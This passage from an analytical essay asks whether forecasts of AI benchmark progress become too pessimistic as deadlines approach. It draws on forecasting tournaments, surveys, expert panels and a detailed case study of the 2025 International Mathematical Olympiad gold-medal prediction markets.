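| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected accuracy on MATH to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they predicted even that much progress, and he suspects most machine-learning researchers would have predicted less.

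The forecasts looked so bad partly because Hypermind's interface capped the spread of the distributions that participants could enter, so very unsure participants had to appear more confident than they were. One participant later gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with a tool that had no such cap. AI's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

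The cap would matter even more in a test for late drift. Forecasters should become more certain as a deadline approaches, but if the interface made their early forecasts look too certain, their distributions can't narrow as much as their beliefs do. Comparing early and late distributions would lead an organiser to underestimate how much the forecasters had learned.

Google researchers published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

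Forecasting for that year had closed at the end of September 2021, so nobody could revise their forecast in June. Suppose the question had stayed open, and a forecaster had noticed in mid-June that the record was still around 7% and lowered her forecast to 8%. That would have been sensible given the public information. Two weeks later it would have looked like severe late pessimism, and an analysis of that question alone could not have shown that her update was reasonable.

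In the second year, the Hypermind forecasts for June 2023 closed on 14 August 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell within the predicted range, but the MMLU result was far above its range. In July 2022, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. The aggregate may have included forecasts left over from the year before. A participant asked whether it did, but doesn't seem to have received an answer.

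Steinhardt made his own forecasts that July. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus forecasts from the same day were similar but slightly higher. Both sets of forecasts were much closer to the results than the 2021 forecasts had been, probably because everyone had just seen how quickly record scores could rise.

Metaculus' questions on MATH are more useful for studying revisions, because the site publishes a timeline of the crowd's forecast. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's final median for June 2023 was 76.3%, and the result was just below its 25th percentile of 70.7%. In July 2022, the crowd had been only a little more optimistic than Steinhardt, so its forecast seems to have moved further above the result over time, the opposite of late pessimistic drift. The question's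 rules may have contributed to this, because they excluded the better method, which would have brought the result close to the crowd's median.

Another question, Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), stayed open from December 2021 until its deadline on 1 January 2025. The final median was 95.05%, close to the result of 94.8%, but by then forecasters could look up the current record and had little left to predict. The middle half of the crowd's distribution still ran from 92.9% to 97.2%. That spread may come partly from stale forecasts and partly from doubts about which scores would count.

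### Superforecasters before and after Minerva

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was under way when Minerva appeared. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks to humanity, with 172 questions on topics including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had an incentive to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Most entered their initial forecasts around July and their final ones around October.

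In the initial stage, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The Minerva model had come within five points of that score in 2022, but most superforecasters seem not to have known about it. The AI experts' initial forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they already knew about Minerva's result.

Superforecasters raised their forecasts by October, and one participant cited the Hypermind miss as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the increases were still too small. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the score on MMLU would. For the experts' revised forecasts, the chances were 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU. If the 2022 forecasts had been calibrated, later estimates like these would have averaged about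 5% over many questions.

This fits the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, in which people underreacted to strong evidence. But it is only one case, and scores on both benchmarks rose for much the same reason: language models got better. The revision also came more than a year before the deadline, so it was not caused by a result being near.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how much probability each of the two groups had given to the AI results that occurred.

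| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this suggests pessimism depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they are far from independent. If one underlying cause settled all four, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Even then, the superforecasters look too pessimistic, while the experts might just have been unlucky.

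General pessimism about technology doesn't explain why both groups underestimated AI, because they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon removal. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

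Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so a tournament's overall ranking can hide a large difference on AI. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. There was only weak evidence that the median of their forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Organisers can calculate a trend forecast with little effort, so it makes sense to publish one next to the crowd's.

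Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people in the tournament discussed their disagreements about long-term risks for four months, but neither side changed the other's views much. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people feel freer to look for evidence that supports their view when feedback is less likely to embarrass them.

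If that is right, people might moderate their forecasts as the deadline approaches, which would resemble the effect of accountability on students' predictions. But Karger and colleagues compared forecasts about near and distant events that people made at the same time. Nobody in the tournament was still forecasting when a deadline arrived, because revisions ended on 31 October 2022, almost three years before the olympiad result.

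### One announcement in the middle of a survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran the 421-person survey about 2025 that Epoch AI later analysed. It collected forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. In December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

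The survey's overall median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but Epoch AI found that the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The forecast would have looked like one of the worst in the field if the survey had closed in mid-December, and slightly too optimistic if it had opened at New Year.

Epoch AI interprets the later forecasts as a slight overreaction to o3, but a difference between two ways of testing could account for the whole overshoot. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while the best score for o3 in Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the forecasting question, was about 18.7%. A forecaster who expected the record to double during 2025 would have predicted 48% starting from OpenAI's figure and 37% starting from Epoch AI's.

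We can't be certain that anyone changed their mind, because AI Digest compared people who answered before the announcement with others who answered after it, and the later group may have been more optimistic anyway. The organisers also updated the reference scores on the survey page several weeks after the survey opened. These differences are too small to explain most of the shift of about 40 points, but a survey of this kind can't measure a small drift.

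On the other benchmarks, the errors went both ways.

| Question | Record or level shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
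| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Several of these errors have a cause other than optimism or pessimism about AI. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents based their forecasts on o3's reported score of 71.7%. AI Digest later explained that it didn't count this score because the model was credited with the best of five attempts at each problem. The record that counted was 62% at the end of December, so those respondents underestimated how much AI still had to improve to reach a given score.

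On Cybench, the survey page listed the record as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents' forecasts were also low partly because they expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The RE-Bench forecast may also have been less accurate than it looks. The result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and nobody had tested two other leading models that might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year-end record wasn't set on quite the same test that people had forecast.

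An outdated starting figure explains less of the error on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion included an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents often expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the seven numeric questions, 77% of these ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. On the revenue question, only 58% did. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

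The rules for the survey's question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk could have made forecasts fall as the deadline approached. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the rating system that the question relied on, and AI Digest announced that it would be unable to resolve the question. Epoch AI's final results nevertheless count it as a yes. If people had been able to revise their forecasts, many would have had good reason to lower them in the spring, and in December their caution would have looked like pessimism.

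AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026, but hasn't scored it yet.

### A panel overtaken by its own questions

When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the average answer rose a little among experts and superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25 on the ten-level scale.

Most individuals did not change much either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. The small rise in the averages therefore came from many people moving in both directions, not from everyone becoming slightly more impressed by AI.

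Sarma and colleagues hope that surveying the same panel repeatedly will help separate real updating from noise and identify the experts who update best. Neither is possible yet with this question, because nobody will know the answer until 2040. The panel's shorter-term questions can be scored much sooner, and events overtook several of them within weeks.

In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

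A reader pointed out that the score came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The jump was real, but on such a small test, a couple of lucky solutions can make a sensible forecast look badly wrong.

In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's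 Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast for December and less than half an hour below those of the experts and superforecasters.

Even people who knew these tests very well made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey and now works at METR, made new forecasts on 14 January 2026. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

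The largest errors were on mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. As a panelist in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

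Forecasts about unsolved problems were further off. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

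A 60% forecast is not badly wrong when the event happens, but the timing matters too. If the chance had been the same every year until 2040, a 60% forecast would have put about 6% on the first year. Todd had put 7% on it happening by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd also cites, the median estimate for AI solving such a problem was around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

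### Whether Todd's scorecard is fair

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public did worst, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

A scorecard like this is likely to exaggerate how pessimistic forecasters were, because Todd published it in October and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. Since a benchmark record can't fall, results in October could show that a December forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's own forecast that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too optimistic, but he could only say so provisionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports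 of forecasts that came true within weeks have the same problem, because forecasts that haven't been overtaken are less newsworthy.

This can't explain the error on FrontierMath, because a forecast of 32% was wrong by more than 60 points whatever happened in the last three months of the year. It matters more for close forecasts, such as the one for METR's time horizons. If the record had stayed at 3.1 hours until December, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have been slightly too high.

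Todd gives two reasons for his own errors: in early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to deal with the uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

His other mistake was to measure progress on benchmarks in percentage points. When AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% often takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. Someone who sees a benchmark go from 2% to 4% in six months and adds two points every half-year will predict 10% after another 18 months. Doubling the odds every six months gives about 25%. The gap between these two forecasts is small at first and grows quickly, so this mistake causes the largest errors on long-range questions about hard new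 benchmarks and smaller errors in the last month before the deadline.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. If other forecasters learned the same lessons, their forecasts on open questions would have tended to rise.

Some optimistic forecasts were also inaccurate. Progress has so far moved at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

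### What recurs, and what could reveal a late drift

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in the Metaculus tournament, the first Hypermind round, the XPT and the expert panel. In AI Digest's survey, they underestimated scores on two of five benchmarks by a wide margin. But the crowd was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, adversarial images and the 2023 score on MATH. Superforecasters tended to expect less progress than AI experts did.

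These contests are not independent evidence. Minerva's results exceeded both the Hypermind forecasts and the initial XPT forecasts. Both contests included MATH and MMLU, and both AI Digest's survey and the expert panel included FrontierMath. A list of 15 benchmarks on which scores exceeded forecasts might reflect four or five real surprises, each of which raised several scores.

Errors outside benchmarks are less consistent. The Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated economic indicators before 2023, while forecasters in 2025 and 2026 heavily underestimated revenue. Superforecasters on the expert panel expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

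For late drift, the timing of the forecasts matters more than the size of the errors.

| Contest | Time from last forecast to deadline | Usable for a test of late drift |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI Progress | From under a year to about two years after closing | Only questions that stayed open until near the deadline |
| Hypermind, 2022 and 2023 results | Nine to ten months | No |
| XPT | More than a year | No |
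| AI Digest 2025 | Eleven months | No |
| Expert panel, questions on the end of 2026 | Seven months or more | Only if the organisers repeat the questions in the autumn |
| Metaculus questions open until their deadline | Days | Yes, with enough of them |

Only Metaculus has published forecasts that run up to the deadline on a fair number of AI questions. By 2023, it had counted 152 resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numeric. About 80 independent numeric results would be enough to detect a moderate shift, equivalent to moving from 30% to 20%. But many of these questions share a cause, and some closed long before they resolved, so the usable number is probably much smaller. That number has grown since 2023, and the first step in testing for a shift would be to check which questions stayed open.

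Early pessimism makes the test harder to interpret. Suppose forecasters on a set of AI questions average 20% six months before the deadline, 25% one month before and 22% in the last week, counting milestones already reached as 100%. If 40% of the milestones are reached by the deadline, the forecasts were 15 points too low a month before it and 18 points too low in the last week. Only the last three points could come from forecasters becoming more pessimistic late on. An organiser who had saved only the final forecasts could wrongly attribute all 18 points to the approaching deadline.

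Good news can also hide a late drift in forecasts. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters who started too low kept seeing records broken, so their probabilities should have risen on average. If catching up raises a crowd's forecast by five points a month and nervousness lowers it by three, the forecast still rises by two, and only a comparison with the outcomes can reveal the loss.

Prediction markets record every trade until a question closes, so they are the best remaining source for forecasts in the last days before a deadline. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the olympiad gold medal, and traders were still betting on the outcome when the contest took place in July 2025.

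## A worked case: the olympiad gold medal markets of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. According to a forum comment posted soon afterwards, the market odds of an AI gold had dropped from about 50% to about 26% in the week before the news. The traders may have had good reasons for lowering the odds, even though the drop looks just like late pessimistic drift.

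### Prices before the contest

The main Manifold question came from a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In February 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's gold medal effort, had also been pessimistic. In 2021, as Steinhardt's PhD student, he predicted that AI would score only 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

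Forecasts then became more optimistic for several years. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the median answers to a question about when an AI would win gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024.

That month, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, which was worth a silver medal. They exceeded the contest's time limits, taking up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The price in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose 20 points when an article leaked the result, and another 30 when DeepMind announced it. By January 2025, after OpenAI announced o3, it had reached about 85%.

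A second Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had stricter rules. It would resolve as yes only if an AI earned a gold medal score on the 2025 problems within the human time limits and the result was reported by 20 August. The price was 77% in January, when 52 people had traded on the question. It was 69% with 142 traders and 52% with 216.

According to the forum comment, this long slide began in March with the USAMO, an American contest in the same format. The leading public language models scored below 5% on it, but in early April Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased version of the same model, had solved one of the medium-hard problems. The price therefore fell while the published scores improved.

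Traders on the main question had mostly expected a system like AlphaProof to win, so the language models' scores should not have mattered much to them. They had no news about AlphaProof itself. One trader complained in January that it "hasn't made any noise since July", and another replied that the next version would probably appear around the following July.

### What a week of silence was worth

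The exams took place on 15 and 16 July. When a question depends on a single scheduled event, the forecast should stay level on average until the event, so the passing of time does not explain a fall in the week before the result. There was also no rush to report a success, since the stricter question allowed until 20 August and the main one until the end of the year.

The forum comment gives a different reason, which is that traders had seen no news of anyone trying. Silence can be evidence. Let p be the forecast before the silence, and let q be the chance that, if an AI had won gold, the public would already know. If nobody falsely claims a gold, Bayes' rule gives the forecast after the silence as

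p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p).

Silence multiplies the odds of a gold by 1 − q. A fall in probability from 50% to 26% takes the odds from 1 to about 0.35, so the fall is justified if q is about 65%.

| Chance that a gold would already be public | Right forecast after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 65% | 26% |
| 90% | 9% |

The organisers had asked the labs to delay announcing their results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Mikhail Samin, who wrote that IMO officials and the cooperating AI companies met on 16 July and agreed on no announcements before 28 July. The AI company Harmonic also gave 28 July as the date in a public post on 20 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

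OpenAI was not part of that agreement. Its researcher Noam Brown said that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and one of the contest's graders complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals. DeepMind then brought its announcement forward to 21 July, and Harmonic kept to the 28th.

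A lab that followed either request would not have announced a gold before the evening of 19 July. Some labs could not have announced earlier anyway, because their models' solutions had not been marked. The grader describes employees of another AI company bringing laptops to the dinner after the ceremony and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

An early announcement was still possible, because a result can leak, as one did in 2024. With q at 10%, the forecast should have dropped from 50% to 47%.

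It would be unfair to judge traders on 18 July by a request that became public two days later. But they did know that DeepMind had announced its 2024 silver medal on 25 July, eight days after the second exam. By 18 July 2025, only two days had passed since that year's second exam. Someone who relied on the 2024 precedent might have set q at 20% and ended up at 44%. To justify 26%, they would have needed to think that a winning lab would probably have announced its result by then.

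The right forecast would have stayed nearly flat until the ceremony and then dropped steeply if late July had passed without an announcement. If 90% of winning labs would have announced their result by early August, the lack of an announcement by then would have justified a forecast of 9%. So the traders who lowered their forecast to 26% on 18 July made a sensible adjustment about ten days too early.

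Traders were still arguing about this delay in 2026. On Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad*, one trader said the question should close within a week of the contest, because in 2025 labs had announced their results three to five days after the second exam. The question's creator replied that grading takes time, that the olympiad's organisers may ask for a delay, and that a lab may want to announce after a competitor to draw attention away from it. A forecasting tournament's organisers could avoid this argument by asking forecasters for q directly: "If an AI wins gold, what is the chance that we will know by 19 July?"

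### Silence about taking part

Before 15 July there were no results to report, and the labs had said little about whether they would take part. Some traders saw this as the main uncertainty. One commented on the main question that the biggest unknowns were whether the organisers would choose problems that AI finds hard and whether top labs would invest much in the contest.

Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results at all. If a trader accepts the 70% and ignores every other system, an overall forecast of 50% implies a 71% chance that Google takes part and publishes, because 0.71 × 0.70 is about 0.50. A fall in the forecast to 26% implies that this chance has dropped to 37%.

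For silence alone to cause that drop, a lab that was going to take part would need a 76% chance of saying so beforehand. This is higher than the 65% in the first calculation because labs that take part and fail would also have announced their plans, so silence is evidence against some of the failures as well as the successes and moves the forecast less.

Was 76% plausible? Epoch AI was surprised that Google had published so little about AlphaProof since the 2024 olympiad, despite other well-known contests where it could have shown off the system. Epoch thought Google might have stopped investing in AlphaProof. That is a fair reason for some doubt, but the lack of news had already lasted almost a year by July, so the price should have reflected it long before the final week.

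OpenAI's effort would have been very hard to see from outside. The three people behind it worked on it for about two months, according to their interview in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. In comments collected in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), Brown said the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. He also said that the IMO had invited the company to a version of the contest with computer-checked proofs, and that it had declined. A trader who heard only about the refusal would have wrongly become more pessimistic.

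### Other reasons for the fall

Some real news came out in the final week. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics contests, ran the public models on the new problems, and none came close to gold. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 31% of the points, and xAI's Grok 4 got 11.9%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how, one day before OpenAI's announcement, people were treating such scores as proof that AI was still weak.

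Another Manifold question helps to show how much these scores should have mattered. In early July, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%. If the chance of any AI winning gold was 50%, and 12 of those points came from published models, then ruling out the published models leaves

(50 − 12) / (100 − 12) = 43%.

Only nine people had traded on that question, so the 12% is a rough figure. Even at 20%, though, the answer would be 37.5%, still well above 26%. Anyone who dropped to 26% because of MathArena's scores gave too much weight to models that few traders had expected to win.

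Combining both adjustments, by starting from 43% and then updating on the silence with q between 10% and 20%, gives a forecast of 38% to 41%. If the price really was 50% a week earlier and that price was fair, the right forecast on 18 July was about 40%, and the traders were roughly 14 points too low. This estimate depends on a precedent from a single year and a market with nine traders, so the traders' error could easily have been 5 points or 20.

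The exam problems should, if anything, have made traders more optimistic. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six problems were unusually easy and no harder than problems AI systems had already solved. The sixth was so hard that no AI solved it. Once the problems were public, a trader who knew both the contest and the models could have seen that five correct solutions were within reach.

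Resolution risk is the chance that an AI succeeds but the question doesn't resolve as yes. Traders in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had worried about this for months, since the answer depended on whether Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged the result. One trader feared being told that the prediction had come true "in spirit" but not by the letter of the bet. Others worried that a lab would enter a model that had already seen the problems. Christiano eased some of these worries by confirming in the comments that only the 2025 contest would count, and only for an AI built before it.

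These worries were reasonable. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that, after the contest, the IMO's president said the organisation "cannot validate the methods" the labs had used. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, also objects to claims that solutions had been "officially graded", when some companies had only consulted a couple of individual graders. But the market price should have reflected all of these doubts since the spring. The rule hadn't changed, so it can't explain a sudden fall in July unless many traders read it for the first time that week.

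Thin trading looks less likely on the main question. In January, an order of 5,000 mana, Manifold's play money, moved its price by only one point, from 81% to 82%. Unless the market was much less liquid by July, a 24-point move would have required large orders or many sellers. But it's unclear from the forum comment which market its figures come from, and some of the smaller markets would have been much easier to move.

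Some traders may also have watched each other for signs of inside knowledge. By 1 July, according to Manifold, a commenter on the stricter question suspected that another trader had inside information. If people expect lab employees to bet on their own results, a few days without heavy buying also count as silence and could justify a higher q. The absence of heavy buying would have been a poor guide in this case, because so few people at OpenAI seem to have known the result.

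As for bracing, the traders stood to lose only play money, and those who held NO shares had as much reason to brace for bad news as those who held YES shares.

Manifold records the time and size of every trade, so anyone can compare these explanations for the fall in price with the trades.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| No results had appeared | Most of the fall comes after the exams ended on 16 July |
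| Doubt that any lab would take part | Most of the fall comes before 15 July |
| Too much weight on public models | The price drops within hours of MathArena's scores |
| Resolution risk | The main question falls further than the stricter one |
| Thin trading | One or two accounts cause most of the fall, and the price soon partly recovers |
| Bracing | Holders of yes shares sell in the last days without any news, while people with no position don't bet on no |

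Several of these explanations could be true at once. The record would be better than my guess, but I think overreaction to weak evidence fits what is known better than bracing does. Traders had two weak pieces of bad news, the missing announcements and the public models' scores, and Augenblick and colleagues found in experiments that people give weak signals too much weight.

### How much the medal itself proves

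The gold medals add little to the case against the traders. They were about 1.9 times as likely under a forecast of 50% as under one of 26%, and 1.5 times as likely under the 40% estimated above as under 26%. Christiano made a similar calculation about his disagreement with Yudkowsky in his 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%.

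Luck also played a part. Epoch AI notes that, by the ratings of the American team's coach, only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems this easy. With one more hard problem, both labs might have stopped at silver, and 26% would have looked like a good forecast. It would still have been too low for anyone who started at 50% and reached it by overestimating how soon a winning lab would announce its result. The calculation about silence is therefore a better reason to criticise the traders than the result.

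One contest can't show that AI forecasters usually become too pessimistic near a deadline, even if it shows that a price fell shortly before a success and that a particular justification for the fall depends on an implausible number.

### The same medals under different rules

OpenAI's and DeepMind's results met the stricter Manifold question's main conditions a month before its deadline. A trader who had bet yes on the main question later reported a small profit. By 22 July, the mathematics option in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had also resolved yes. Other questions about the same contest had very different outcomes.

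| Question | What a yes required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main question | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges a gold by an AI built before the contest | Yes bettors made a profit |
| Manifold, publicly accessible model | People outside the lab could use the model before the contest | Resolved no on 29 July 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2025 | Either of two named prize bodies shows that an AI has won | Yes shares fell to 0.1 cents |
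| Polymarket, 2026 | The same, for 2026 | Yes shares fell to between 15 and 22 cents after AI systems got perfect scores |

The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) wanted to prevent the AI from having information about the solutions. Both models that won gold were unreleased, so they didn't count, and the creator resolved the question as no based on MathArena's scores. A trader objected that a new paper reported a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro with clever prompting. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and promised to pay yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts worked on the 2026 problems.

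Someone who looked only at public models in July 2025 would have forecast this question well and the main question badly. The two questions have such similar titles that some traders probably treated them as the same.

Polymarket's question depended on the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, two projects that set their own conditions for a winning AI. Yudkowsky had noticed in 2022 that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Neither lab had published its model, so the requirement greatly hurt the chances of people who bet on yes. More than 900 people traded about a million dollars' worth of shares on the question, so its price near zero reflected more than a few careless orders. The price was a good forecast of what the two projects would announce,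 but it did not measure whether AI could win gold.

Months before the contest, a trader on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at about 70%. Another suggested that the real-money questions were about open-source AI. If so, the two prices were for different events, and their average of 50% would not have been a forecast of either.

At the July 2026 olympiad, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026). Manifold's question about a perfect score had been at 62% in February, and one trader found it "weird" that the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year. The two gold medals came during that year, but they may have given traders little reason to move the price, because the labs' systems had solved the five easier problems and failed on the hardest one.

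The price of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* was a misleading measure of AI's ability. Yes shares traded at 82 cents in June 2026, a month before the contest. Orrery's *The market moved* put them at 57 cents by late July. After AI earned perfect scores, which was better than the market's title required, the price was between 15 and 22 cents, about three-quarters below its June level.

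The rules were the same as in 2025, when two gold medals had not been enough, so the June price was probably the mistake. Traders seem to have bet based on the market's title before reading the rules, unless they expected an open-source model to win one of the prizes. Only 99 people had traded by June, and with about $1,600 available to trade against, a few hundred dollars could have moved the price a long way in either direction.
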